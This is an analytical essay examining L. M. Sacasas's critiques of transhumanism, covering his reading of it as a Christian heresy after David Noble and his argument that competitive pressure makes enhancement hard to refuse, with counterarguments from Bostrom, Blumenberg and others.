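# L. M. Sacasas on transhumanism and human limits

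## Sacasas and the transhumanism he criticises

L. M. Sacasas, also known as Michael Sacasas, is an American essayist who writes about technology and the moral life. He sometimes writes about transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, suffering and limited intelligence. He opposes it, and thinks transhumanists have kept the hopes of Christianity but removed God from them. He also argues that people will find it hard to turn down the happiness transhumanists offer, because those who refuse will fall behind, and that some of the limits transhumanists want to abolish are part of a good human life.

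Sacasas has made these arguments in a few short pieces over about ten years, not in a systematic treatise, so anyone who wants to assess them has to piece them together. It also helps to know transhumanists' own arguments, because he only outlines them.

### The essayist and his texts

Sacasas completed a master's degree in theology at Reformed Theological Seminary in 2002. He then did doctoral work at the University of Central Florida on technology and society, with particular attention to the political theorist Hannah Arendt. He now directs the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, which draws on the Christian tradition in the classes, lectures and coffeehouse it runs for people at the University of Florida.

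Sacasas's interest in technology goes back to his theology degree. He told Zachary Davis in Wayfare's *What Are People For* that he was reading the sociologist Craig Gay, who asks why so many Christians profess a faith but live as practical atheists. Gay looks for the answer in the economic, political and technological structures that shape people's habits. One of his chapters led Sacasas to Arendt, Martin Heidegger, the historian Lewis Mumford and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. In *The Frailest Thing*, Sacasas adds the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Walter Ong, the philosopher Albert Borgmann, and Ivan Illich, a priest turned critic of industrial society. Illich and the Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry influenced what Sacasas says about limits. In a blog post called *A Political Question of the First Order*, he quotes an early statement of the complaint against transhumanism,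 Arendt's 1958 remark that the man of the future seems possessed by "a rebellion against human existence as it has been given".

Sacasas wrote the blog The Frailest Thing for more than ten years. Its name comes from Pascal, who wrote that only life, the frailest thing in the world, stands between us and heaven or hell. In 2019 Sacasas gathered 100 entries, by his account a little over a tenth of the blog, into an e-book. Only two of the titles mention transhumanism or human enhancement. Most of the other entries concern social media, attention, memory, privacy and the ethics of everyday devices. He has since replaced the blog with a newsletter, The Convivial Society, whose title pays homage to Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and Ellul's *The Technological Society*. He has also written for *The New Atlantis*, *Comment* and *Plough*.

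A handful of texts carry his view of transhumanism:

- *The Transhumanist Promise: Happiness You Cannot Refuse*, a blog post. It dates from 2014, to judge by his reference to "last year's" Global Future 2045 conference, which met in 2013. This is his one direct treatment of the movement.
- *Are Human Enhancement and AI Incompatible?*, a blog post responding to an extract from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014.
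- *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015), which sets transhumanism inside what the historian David Noble called the religion of technology. The Hedgehog Review republished the piece without its original ending, where Sacasas had given Berry the last word on the necessity of limits.
- The Convivial Society's *Apocalyptic AI* (2023). Sacasas reuses whole paragraphs of the 2015 essay here and applies them to artificial intelligence.
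- *Secularization Comes for the Religion of Technology* (2024), on techno-optimist manifestos, the dispute over Sam Altman at OpenAI, and the effective altruist and effective accelerationist movements.
- The Wayfare interview, from 2022 or later, in which he says most plainly why he thinks limits are good.

The 2014 post is about as long as a newspaper column, and Sacasas concedes in it that a "robust challenge" to the transhumanist vision was "well-beyond the scope of this blog post". He never wrote that challenge at length. His later texts develop the religious argument much further than his other arguments, so some of his views on happiness and coercion are set out in only a few paragraphs.

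### The three aims

Sacasas took his 2014 summary of transhumanism from an introductory video by the British Institute of Posthuman Studies, an advocacy group that divides the programme into "super-longevity", "super-intelligence" and "super well-being". He notes that he is describing the vision "at least as embraced by this particular group". This division represents the movement fairly, even though it comes from a short promotional video, because the movement's most careful philosopher uses nearly the same one.

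That philosopher is Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. In his 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom identifies three capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy and active, in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to events and people with fitting feelings. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of these capacities far beyond anything a present human could reach without new technology. Someone with an ordinary mind and ordinary moods who stayed in good health for five hundred years would qualify, so a posthuman need not be a machine or belong to a new species.

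Transhumanists argue for super-longevity on the grounds that ageing is what makes diseases such as cancer and dementia likely. A patient cured of one at eighty-five will soon develop the other, so treating them one at a time can add only a few years of life, while slowing ageing would delay them all. Transhumanists therefore think medicine should target ageing itself. Most people regard ageing as a natural part of life rather than a disease, but transhumanists don't accept this as a reason to leave it untreated, because smallpox was natural too.

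Bostrom made the point through a story in 2005, in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant". A dragon demands thousands of human lives every day. People cannot kill it, so they organise the deliveries efficiently, and their wise men explain that the dragon gives life its meaning. When engineers build a missile that can kill it, many people oppose its use. The dragon dies, and the king regrets that his subjects did not start work on the missile years earlier, when they could have. Bostrom suggests that respectable philosophy about accepting death may have begun as a way of coping with something nobody could change. If so, it should be reconsidered once somebody can change it. The fable is a strong account of what lies behind some arguments for mortality, but it assumes that death resembles a predator that comes from outside, which Sacasas would dispute.

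Transhumanists disagree about how far to go. Sacasas attributes to them a "pursuit of immortality", a phrase that fits the American inventor Ray Kurzweil much better than the German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner. Sorgner, who defends transhumanism, rejects the word "immortality" because he thinks no naturalist can take the idea seriously, and he says the aim is a longer healthy life. John Danaher reports this position in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* and agrees that the movement should not tie itself to an unrealistic faith that technology will save us, but he wants to keep more of its utopianism than Sorgner does. In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, a review of Sorgner's book, Beranek likewise describes the goals as collective survival and individual flourishing.

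Kurzweil is also the best-known advocate of super-intelligence. He argues from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of information technology to build the next, so capability grows exponentially, and people who extrapolate in a straight line keep underestimating it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045. He means a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, with people merging their intelligence with that of their machines. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects tiny devices in the brain to link it to computers outside the skull. He also expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" by the early 2030s, when each year of research would add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. Sacasas describes the Singularity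 as the point at which humans and machines become "practically indistinguishable", which covers the merger but leaves out Kurzweil's argument about pace.

Super well-being is the transhumanist aim that troubles Sacasas most, and its main theorist is the British philosopher Pearce. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes that humanity use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. *It's the End of the World as We Know It and We Feel Fantastic* reports that his followers, who call themselves abolitionists, regard psychological suffering as preventable and unnecessary. Pearce starts from the "hedonic treadmill", an idea the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced in 1971, which holds that people tend to drift back to their usual level of happiness after a great gain or loss. If the treadmill is real, better wages and better politics will not lift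 people's mood for long. Pearce concludes that the usual level itself has to change, and because it is partly heritable, he proposes changing it genetically.

Abolitionists take the same approach to physical pain. Genetic variants affect how much pain a person feels, and abolitionists expect parents to choose the milder ones for their children. But pain warns us of injury, and people born unable to feel it do hurt themselves badly. Pearce answers that the warning does not have to be agony. He imagines people living along "gradients of bliss", where a drop from very happy to merely happy would carry the information that misery carries now. Whether a mild dip would make anyone pull a hand from a hot stove is a hard empirical question. Pearce's position is still more careful than the slogan of permanent ecstasy that people sometimes attribute to him.

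The makers of the video ask parents whether they would not spare their child chronic depression, anxiety and a low pain threshold if they could. *Happiness and its Malcontents*, a critical piece from Concordia University Irvine, a Christian university, treats the appeal of the other promises as dependent on this third one, since a long and very clever life could still be miserable. Bostrom, whose version is broader than Pearce's, wants feelings to fit their occasions, which allows for grief at a funeral.

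### From curing to enhancing

Human enhancement means using technology to raise human capacities, not only to cure illness. Most people approve of cures but many hesitate over enhancements, so the case for transhumanism depends heavily on how transhumanists argue from cures to enhancements.

If a drug restores the failing memory of a seventy-year-old woman, it does her good because she can again follow a conversation, recognise her grandchildren and finish a novel. That reason doesn't depend on how good the average human memory is. If a second dose made her memory better than it was at thirty, and she got still more from conversations and novels, anyone who approved the first dose for those benefits would have the same reason to approve the second. To refuse it, they would need a further premise, that the ordinary human level matters in itself.

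The reasoning has a gap. Raising a patient's dangerously low blood pressure is good, but raising it past the normal level is not, because the best blood pressure is near the one healthy people already have. Perhaps lifespan or memory is like that. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord tried to close the gap in 2006 with their "reversal test". If someone thinks that raising average human intelligence would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, they are claiming that intelligence is now at or near its ideal level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they owe an explanation. Without one, the most likely cause of their belief is a bias towards the status quo.

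The test only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord list ways to meet it: evolution may have tuned the trait, the transition may have too many drawbacks, or the risks may be too great. Sacasas would have to offer a different explanation, that some limits are part of what makes human goods good. Much of the interest of his third argument lies in whether he can.

In 2008 Bostrom concluded only that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He did not say that every posthuman life would be good, or that anybody must want one. In a 2005 essay, "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", he called for enhancements to be widely available and for adults to have broad discretion over which ones to use. Levin (2024), in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, describes other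 transhumanists who think engineering posthumans should be humanity's top priority. Levin is a critic, but the strand of the movement she describes is real. Sacasas's charge of coercion is easier to make against people who think enhancement is a duty than against people who want to permit it.

Another argument concerns the far future. Ord points out that trillions of years may lie ahead, against some 200,000 for *Homo sapiens* so far. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* observes that the difficulty is deciding who will enjoy them, since bodies that need oxygen, water and food will never reach other galaxies. For a transhumanist, this is a reason to change the bodies. A critic objects, in a chapter of *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), the volume that contains Bostrom's essay, that a movement so willing to support many ways of not being human has accepted human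 extinction.

### Two schools that share a word

Sacasas sometimes writes "Posthumanist" where he means transhumanist. In the 2014 post he refers to "the Posthumanist promise" and the technologies that "Posthumanists" are counting on. His usage is understandable, given the name of the institute whose video he was discussing, but readers could confuse transhumanism with critical posthumanism, an academic school associated with N. Katherine Hayles and Cary Wolfe. Critical posthumanism questions the humanist picture of the self as autonomous, rational and separate from its body, its tools and other animals.

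Transhumanists mostly accept that picture and want to give the self more power. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes them as placing humans and posthumans on a single scale and expecting people to develop into posthumans as apes developed into people. In *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), Wolfe criticises transhumanism as an intensification of humanism.

In the 2014 post, the mix-up leads Sacasas to quote Hayles as evidence that transhumanists despise the body. The quotation, about people who regard their bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being", comes from *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), where Hayles describes such a culture as her nightmare. She hopes instead for a posthuman who accepts finitude, the condition of being mortal, embodied and limited. On that point she is closer to Sacasas than to Kurzweil, although she does not rely on a doctrine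 of creation.

### The movement in 2026

In 2014 Sacasas thought transhumanism was drifting from the fringes towards the mainstream. By 2026 its hopes appear most often in discussions of AI, frequently without being called transhumanism. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sees in the current promises an old dream that technology will extend the life of the body and free the mind from it, and traces this dream to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In July The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* argued that scholars of AI need the study of religion to understand the enthusiasm of executives, policymakers and military leaders. Zigon (2026), in *The Ends of Life*, discusses "immortalism" alongside catastrophism in an essay on how technology and scientism have led to a moment of nihilism.

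These essayists and scholars are interpreting a culture. They show that others share Sacasas's diagnosis, but they leave open how many people who build or fund AI hope to become posthuman. Levin would say that counting them misses the point, since transhumanists share many of their beliefs and attitudes with the wider culture. Sacasas has lately been addressing that wider culture himself. His class in the Christian Study Center's *Fall Programs* for 2026, "You Are Not a Machine", was about the practice of "soulcraft" in a culture of self-optimization.

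## Transhumanism as a Christian heresy

Sacasas bases his religious argument on *The Religion of Technology* (1997), by the historian David Noble. Noble meant his title "literally and historically," unlike the many writers who compare technology to a religion, usually to mock the crowds at a product launch or the awe with which people talk about algorithms. He argued that Western technology and Western Christianity grew up together, and that engineers went on pursuing Christian goals long after many of them had stopped believing in God.

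### From the monastery to the laboratory

Noble starts with the medieval Christian belief that God made human beings perfect and that they lost this perfection in the Fall, when Adam sinned. According to Noble, Benedictine monks came to see work and their tools as a way to recover it. In the thirteenth century, the English friar Roger Bacon combined this idea with the expectation that Christ would soon return. Drawing on the prophecies of Joachim of Fiore, Bacon saw advances in the practical arts as both a preparation for the coming kingdom and a sign that it was close.

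Some 350 years later, Francis Bacon wanted science to provide "the relief of man's estate". Noble takes this to mean that science would repair the material damage of the Fall while religion repaired the spiritual damage. Bacon supports this reading at the end of the *Novum Organum* (1620), where he writes that humanity lost both its innocence and its power over nature at the Fall, and can partly recover its innocence through faith and its power through the arts and sciences.

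Sacasas retells this history in *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"*, a post on The Frailest Thing. He follows it through Edward Bellamy, who imagined the United States of the year 2000 as a mechanised heaven on earth, to Noble's chapters on nuclear weapons, space flight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. In the AI chapter, Noble describes researchers who hoped for a mind that could outlive its body. One of them, Daniel Crevier, thought that a machine might support a person's mind after death, and that belief in an afterlife was therefore compatible with a scientific view of the mind. Noble remarked that Christ rose in a new body and asked why a machine could not serve as one.

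Noble wanted technologists to give up these dreams, which he thought blinded them to the harm their work did, and hoped to separate technology from Christianity permanently. Sacasas instead uses the history to measure the technologists' hopes against Christian teaching, and concludes that the technologists have kept part of that teaching and thrown out the rest.

### Three new names

Sacasas makes this case in the blog post *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015). He begins with the critic Ian Bogost, who had complained that people treat algorithms as gods and that Enlightenment reason was turning into its opposite. Sacasas replies that no such reversal has happened, because the Enlightenment never got rid of religion. He argues that it kept three Christian ideas under new names: Providence, God's guidance of history, became Progress; Heaven became Utopia; and Grace, the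 divine help needed to reach heaven, became Technology.

Despite the new names, the Enlightenment's story is still the Christian one, in which history is heading towards a perfect end and people need help to get there. But the end now lies inside history, and people provide the help themselves. Sacasas says that the Enlightenment "immanentized the eschaton", a phrase that goes back to the political philosopher Eric Voegelin. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), Voegelin accused modern political movements of trying to achieve on earth the final perfection that Christians expect beyond it. For Sacasas, then, transhumanists are the Enlightenment's most consistent heirs.

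Sacasas admits to "painting with broad strokes", and his argument is very general. He quotes no Enlightenment author. He relies mainly on the historian Leo Marx, who found that by the late nineteenth century Americans had stopped treating better machines as a means to a better republic and had begun to treat them as progress itself. This helps explain how technology became so important, but it doesn't show that technology took over the role of grace. Sacasas could have made a better case with the Marquis de Condorcet, who despised the Church but predicted in the 1790s that human beings would go on improving indefinitely and that medicine would lengthen their lives without any limit anyone could name.

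Sacasas next explains why he calls the result a Christian heresy. It is Christian, he says, because technologists share hopes that Christianity has nurtured, such as the survival of the conscious self after the body dies. It is heretical because they have dropped at least four Christian teachings:

- that human nature is given, and so not ours to redesign;
- that what is wrong with human beings is partly moral;
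- that God saves people by grace;
- that the dead will rise in their bodies.

Of these teachings, the one about moral failure poses the most serious problem for transhumanism, although Sacasas lists it without developing it. Engineers may be able to fix aging and forgetfulness, but if the trouble with people is cruelty or pride, a longer life and a better memory would only give a cruel man more time and skill. Some philosophers who favour enhancement recognise this problem and propose improving people's moral dispositions as well, but it is unclear whether a drug could do that without merely making people docile.

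Sacasas has a weaker case for calling transhumanism Christian than for calling it a heresy. He cites its hope of surviving death, but Plato also taught that the soul outlives the body, and Muslims believe it too. The Christian creeds promise the resurrection of the body, which Sacasas lists among the teachings that technologists have dropped. His best evidence of a Christian inheritance is therefore the story transhumanism tells, with its fall, guided history and perfect end.

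He also notes that the religion of technology seems to have no last judgement. That was nearly true in 2015, the exception being Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. It has remained mostly a joke, and The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* recounts that the musician Grimes and Elon Musk met through a shared joke about it.

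Sacasas then offers a second label, "(post-)Christian fan-fiction". Writers of fan fiction borrow another author's characters and setting but make up their own plot. On this view, technologists imagine how people might fulfill Christian hopes without God's help. The label suits most transhumanists better than "heresy" does, because a heretic claims to teach the true faith and they don't.

### The despised body and the surviving self

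Sacasas had already said in his 2014 post on The Frailest Thing that transhumanism has a "distinctly gnostic pedigree". The ancient gnostics thought that a lesser god had made the material world and that knowledge could free the spirit from it. Sacasas hears the same contempt for matter when transhumanists call the body a "meat sack". In 2023 he added examples from Noble. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had called the body a "bloody mess of organic matter", and the computer designer Danny Hillis had spoken of bugs left over "from when we were animals", a use of the past tense that Sacasas found telling.

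These people did talk about bodies with contempt, and anyone who hopes to copy a mind into a computer has to think the body is replaceable. The charge fits other transhumanists badly. A researcher trying to slow ageing wants people to have more years in their bodies, and Bostrom counts bodily health among the things he would most like to increase. Even Kurzweil and Moravec may not be gnostics. The religion scholar Robert Geraci, whose 2008 article on AI and apocalypse Thelot cites, compared them instead with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, who expected the saved to receive purified bodies in a new world. Voegelin himself came to think he had used gnosticism to explain too much. The label has kept spreading anyway, and VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* now applies it to modernity as a whole and to people who believe they receive spiritual messages through AI.

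Sacasas makes a different argument about Bostrom and Kurzweil in The Frailest Thing's *Are Human Enhancement and AI Incompatible?*. He notes that Kurzweil takes 150 vitamins a day in the hope of living for ever, and wants to remain recognisably Ray Kurzweil in whatever body he ends up with. So the posthuman future still centres on the humanist individual. Sacasas, following Cary Wolfe, calls the longing for that individual's immortality "a thoroughly Western religious project". He then calls it a Christian heresy, "in an obviously provocative move". He also admits that he had not read much of Bostrom.

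He is right that the project is humanist, and Bostrom would agree. It is much harder to show that the project is peculiarly Western. The first emperor of China sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality, and Taoist alchemists spent centuries trying to make one. Noble's own evidence is also mixed, because Moravec's vision ends with the whole universe turned into a single thinking entity, which leaves little room for individuals such as Ray Kurzweil.

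### A faith that is losing its believers

Sacasas returned to the charge of heresy in 2023, in The Convivial Society's *Apocalyptic AI*, and added a theory about modernity. He takes "apocalypse" in its original Greek sense of an uncovering, and argues that AI reveals that the modern world is coming to an end. Modern societies were driven by commitments to the individual person and to overcoming the limits of the human condition. These commitments now conflict, because people have pursued the second so far that it threatens the first. He thinks this outcome was likely from the start, since modern thinkers pictured the human being as a bodiless mind in control of matter. Those most attached to that picture now fear that a bodiless mind will take control of them.

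It is a clever reversal. Carrigan (2023), in *AI as modernity's last stand*, wrote that he doubted the suggestion at first but that his mind kept "circling back to it". But Sacasas's interpretation of people's fears has no bearing on whether those fears are justified. An engineer may have ordinary technical reasons to worry about losing control of a powerful system, whatever he thinks a person is.

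In *Secularization Comes for the Religion of Technology* (2024), also for The Convivial Society, Sacasas applies to technology the claim sociologists used to make that modern people were drifting away from religion. He thinks the dominant religion they have been leaving is the religion of technology. He had described on his blog how this religion was practiced at the New York World's Fair of 1939, where visitors looked down from balconies on a model city of the future while night fell over it and a recording of a thousand-voice choir played. Noble had written mostly about the religion's beliefs, and Sacasas thought the fair showed that it had rituals too. In The Convivial Society's comments he gives EPCOT, the Disney park that began as a plan for a model city, as an example of the decline since then, because it has kept so little of its original vision.

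He means this to explain several things that puzzled people in 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) notes its creedal tone and that "We believe in evolution" appears in it twice. If Sacasas is right, the tone is a sign of weakness, because Andreessen was writing for a public that had begun to doubt, unlike the public that wanted to hope when the 1939 fair was designed.

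The same idea applies to two movements that were then fighting over AI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear that AI could destroy humanity. Effective accelerationists want to build it as fast as possible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, many commentators saw a clash between the two camps. One of Sacasas's readers compared his account to the Reformation, when a single church split into rival ones. On this reading, both camps still believe that technology will decide humanity's final fate, but they disagree about whether it will save or damn us. The comparison fits the accelerationists and the altruists who work on AI, but it doesn't apply to effective altruists who donate money for malaria nets.

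The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* offers some independent support for the claim of decline. It explains the popularity of accelerationism among technologists, many of whom do not work on AI, as a reaction to widespread public worry about their industry. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, takes the opposite view in Nautilus' *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith*. He calls tech the most dominant faith of our time and says he bows to his own phone a couple of hundred times a day. That is evidence of use, but Sacasas is talking about the loss of hope, and plenty of people check their phones constantly while expecting nothing good to come of it.

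### Whose ancestors?

Noble's history is weakest at its beginning. In a footnote to his post on the book, Sacasas says that George Ovitt's work should qualify Noble's account of the Benedictines, but he doesn't say how. He gives more detail in a post on innovation and the Church on The Frailest Thing, where he reports Ovitt's finding that monks consistently put spiritual ends above technical ones and were willing to give up manual work once lay brothers or hired labourers could do it. People who thought that tools would restore them to paradise would be unlikely to have left the use of those tools to others. If Ovitt is right, Noble has to rely on a few writers, such as Roger Bacon, and show that later engineers took their ideas from these writers.

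That is hard to show, and Noble made it harder to test by saying that for many people the religious impulse is "largely unconscious". Engineers then count as evidence for the thesis whether or not they mention God. Sacasas argues more generally that projects as vast as space flight need a motive as strong as religious devotion. His own example counts against his argument, since he says that the Cold War put a man on the moon.

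Sacasas also departs from Noble, who expressly denied that he was calling technology a new secular religion. Sacasas calls it "a secular faith" in a blog post about a bank's automated teller, and in 2014 he called transhumanism "functionally analogous" to the monotheistic faiths. Two movements can be analogous without either descending from the other. People everywhere fear death, and that alone could produce similar hopes. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*, traces ideas about AI to both Western religious culture and universal human longings.

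Bostrom gives a rival genealogy in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005). He begins with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who sought a plant that would save him from death, and continues through the alchemists, the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, Francis Bacon, Condorcet and Darwin. He says transhumanism has its roots in rational humanism. His genealogy overlaps with Noble's, since Bacon fairly belongs in both and Pico argued for human self-creation by retelling the creation of Adam. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "feedback loop" between Christian and pagan learning in this period, which seems more accurate than a purely Christian or purely secular descent.

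When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in the 2000s, a majority said they were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular. This is compatible with Sacasas's view, since people can inherit a Christian hope without knowing where it came from. The survey does count against a cruder version of his view, in which transhumanists are secretly devout.

The philosopher Hans Blumenberg made a deeper objection to the idea of renaming. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), he answered Karl Löwith's argument that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form. Blumenberg pointed out that Christians expect God to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect more of what is already happening. He thought that the moderns had inherited from Christianity the question of where history as a whole is going, and had felt obliged to answer it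 with their own ideas. This fits transhumanism rather well. Kurzweil uses curves of computing power to answer a question that only a doctrine of Providence ever claimed to settle, though the curves are not such a doctrine in disguise.

### What ancestry can and cannot prove

Even if Noble is right about everything, transhumanism's religious origins don't show that it is wrong. Chemistry came out of alchemy, and nobody rejects chemistry for that reason. A longer healthy life is good or bad regardless of who first wished for it. Judging ideas by their origins would also count against Sacasas, whose belief that human nature is a gift is more plainly Christian than anything in Kurzweil.

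The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, takes the comparison with religion further than Sacasas does. According to Religion News Service's *Is a Secular Religion Propelling the AI Race* (2026), Torres left evangelical Christianity, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now regards it and several allied movements as a secular religion that has shaped the major AI companies. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that this is "perfectly natural and not especially sinister". That seems a sufficient answer if the charge is only that these movements are religious.

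Transhumanism's Christian ancestry can still matter when we judge its predictions. A Christian has a reason to think that history will end well, because she believes that God has promised it. Someone who stops believing in God but stays confident needs a new reason. Noble quotes another historian, who says that hopes of total salvation make sense only if there is a God to fulfil them. So when a transhumanist says that the Singularity is inevitable, or that technology will end suffering if nobody gets in its way, it is fair to ask whether he has evidence or has simply inherited the Christian's confidence. Kurzweil would offer his curves of technological progress as evidence, and the argument would then have to be about whether they support his prediction. Bostrom says only that some posthuman lives would be worth having, so he has no such confidence to justify.

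Sacasas also quotes, without developing it, an argument that needs no theology. At a conference in 1972, the philosopher Hans Jonas said that modern projects tend towards final, irreversible situations. He concluded that we should at least avoid bringing these about, since nobody knows what is ultimately good for human beings. Arendt agreed. A transhumanist would answer that waiting is also irreversible for people who die in the meantime, and that slowing ageing commits nobody to a final state. Jonas's rule is a much stronger argument against replacing humanity than against treating people medically.

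### Transhumanists who believe in God

Some religious people welcome the likeness that Sacasas describes. The Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov, who died in 1903, taught that Christians had a duty to use science to raise their dead ancestors. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, can draw on the existing Latter-day Saint teaching that God has a body and that human beings can become like him. The Christian Transhumanist Association followed some years later, and its members see technology as one way to take part in God's work of renewing the world.

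A reader commenting on Sacasas's 2014 post predicted that evangelicals would one day ask whether the Singularity might be God's way of raising the dead. Sacasas came close to the same thought a year later, when he wrote that one could imagine technology fulfilling purposes that God had first revealed in "pre-scientific garb". He turned this into the joke about fan fiction by adding that it would all happen without divine action. Religious transhumanists reject that addition because they think God acts through engineers, much as most Christians think he acts through doctors.

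The charge of heresy becomes a real argument when it is made against Christian transhumanists, because they care whether it is true. They can answer most of it. They believe in grace and sin, and many of them hope for a resurrection of the body, but they deny that human nature is finished. Other Christians are also divided on that point. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* defends the use of AI because the work God has given humanity needs "more than unaided human intelligence". Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, reads the Pope's encyclical as an attempt to counter the secular apocalypses of AI culture. Sacasas's theology gives him a reason to side with those who think human nature is a gift to be received as it is, but a Christian who disagrees can reply that God also gave people the ability to change what they received.

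## Happiness, pressure to enhance, and power over others

Sacasas's second argument needs no theology. In *The Transhumanist Promise: Happiness You Cannot Refuse*, his 2014 post on The Frailest Thing, he argues that people who dislike enhancement will end up accepting it, because refusing will cost them too much. His case comes to roughly this:

1. Transhumanists treat happiness as the absence of suffering and overlook kinds of happiness that include some suffering.
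2. The technologies that are supposed to bring this happiness also bring power, because enhanced people will beat others in competition.
3. People who decline enhancement will therefore fall behind.
4. If people can refuse an offer only by becoming "disadvantaged and marginalized", the offer contains an element of coercion.

Sacasas concludes that transhumanists are prescribing a path to happiness, though they say they are only offering one. He calls the pressure to enhance "tacit coercion".

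The first premise is unfair to Bostrom, who leaves room for grief, and even Pearce has more in mind than comfort. Pearce (2012), in *Reddit Postings*, agreed with a critic that a contented man watching soap operas is in one sense "less alive" than a marathon runner finishing with aching limbs. But people could feel pressure to enhance themselves no matter what transhumanists mean by happiness. Sacasas needs the first premise to explain why giving in to that pressure would be a loss, and his explanation depends on whether hardship has value.

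The second premise has a bigger gap. Sacasas supports it with a forecast by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who predicted in *The Future of Brain Implants* (2014) that people with implants "will outperform others in the everyday contest for jobs and mates", as well as in science, sport and war. An implant for memory or concentration might well have that effect, but it isn't obvious that a gene for cheerfulness would. If the two are available separately, an ambitious person could decline the cheerfulness and would be forced to enhance only her intelligence. Sacasas could plausibly answer that people free of anxiety and depression also do better at work, but he doesn't make this argument.

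"Coercion" may also be the wrong word. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. Defying a threat leaves a person worse off than before, but turning down an offer doesn't. People who sell implants don't threaten anyone, yet once enough other people have bought them, a person who declines is worse off than before, as if she had been threatened. Ordinary competition works like this too, and we don't say that a rival who learns Mandarin has coerced us. "Pressure" is more accurate, and it leaves open whether the pressure is wrong.

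### A hundred applicants and twenty posts

An example with invented numbers shows when this pressure does harm. A hundred equally able people apply for twenty posts. Each post is worth $100,000 more to the person who gets it than her next-best job. A memory implant costs $10,000, and any applicant who has one beats any applicant who doesn't.

| The other 99 applicants | This applicant | Her chance of a post | Her expected gain, less the cost |
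|---|---|---|---|
| All decline | Declines | 20% | $20,000 |
| All decline | Buys | 100% | $90,000 |
| All buy | Buys | 20% | $10,000 |
| All buy | Declines | 0% | $0 |

The applicant does better by buying an implant, whatever the others do. All hundred can work this out, so together they spend a million dollars, and each still has a one-in-five chance. They would all be better off if nobody bought one, but no applicant can bring that about by refusing alone.

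Health is different because one person's good health takes nothing away from her neighbours. Suppose the same $10,000 buys a treatment that gives each person some extra healthy years she values at $50,000. If all hundred buy it, each is $40,000 better off. Someone who declines misses the benefit but is no worse off than before.

Many enhancements would do some of both. If the implant also gave its owner $15,000 worth of enjoyment from books and conversation, everyone would be $5,000 better off if everyone bought one. A person who objected to implants would still lose her chance of a post. So there can be pressure to enhance even when enhancement is good for nearly everybody, and Sacasas would have to show separately that it does harm. The example also counts only the applicants. If the posts are for surgeons, patients benefit from the surgeons' better memories.

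Competition can use up gains in another way. In *Why A Life Made Easier By Technology May Not Necessarily Be Happier*, a later post from 2014, Sacasas discusses the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that when a task gets easier, people demand more of it from themselves and each other. Someone who once wrote a few long letters now writes hundreds of e-mails. Similarly, a drug that let people concentrate for twelve hours might produce a twelve-hour working day.

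### Pahom's last walk

Sacasas thinks the danger will come gradually, with no single disaster to warn people. He compares it to the story of Pahom, the peasant in Tolstoy's *How Much Land Does a Man Need?* (1886). Pahom borrows money to buy forty acres, then quarrels with neighbours whose animals stray onto them. He sells up and moves beyond the Volga, where he gets 125 acres. Then he hears of the Bashkirs, who will sell him as much land as he can walk around in a day for 1,000 roubles, provided he is back where he started by sunset. He walks too far, runs back and drops dead as he arrives. His servant buries him in six feet of ground. Sacasas says that each chance to get more land looked "perfectly rational, safe, and good", but that together they destroyed him.

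This is true of Pahom's early purchases but not of his last walk, when he knows the deadline and keeps going. The story better supports a point Sacasas doesn't mention. Pahom first decides to buy because the other peasants are buying and he is afraid nothing will be left, and the hundred applicants come to buy their implants in the same way.

The comparison shows that a series of sensible steps can end badly, but it gives no reason to think this one will. Spectacles, vaccines and pacemakers were also steps, and few people regret them. To make the comparison work, Sacasas would need to say what corresponds to the grave, or at which step people would begin to lose more than they gained.

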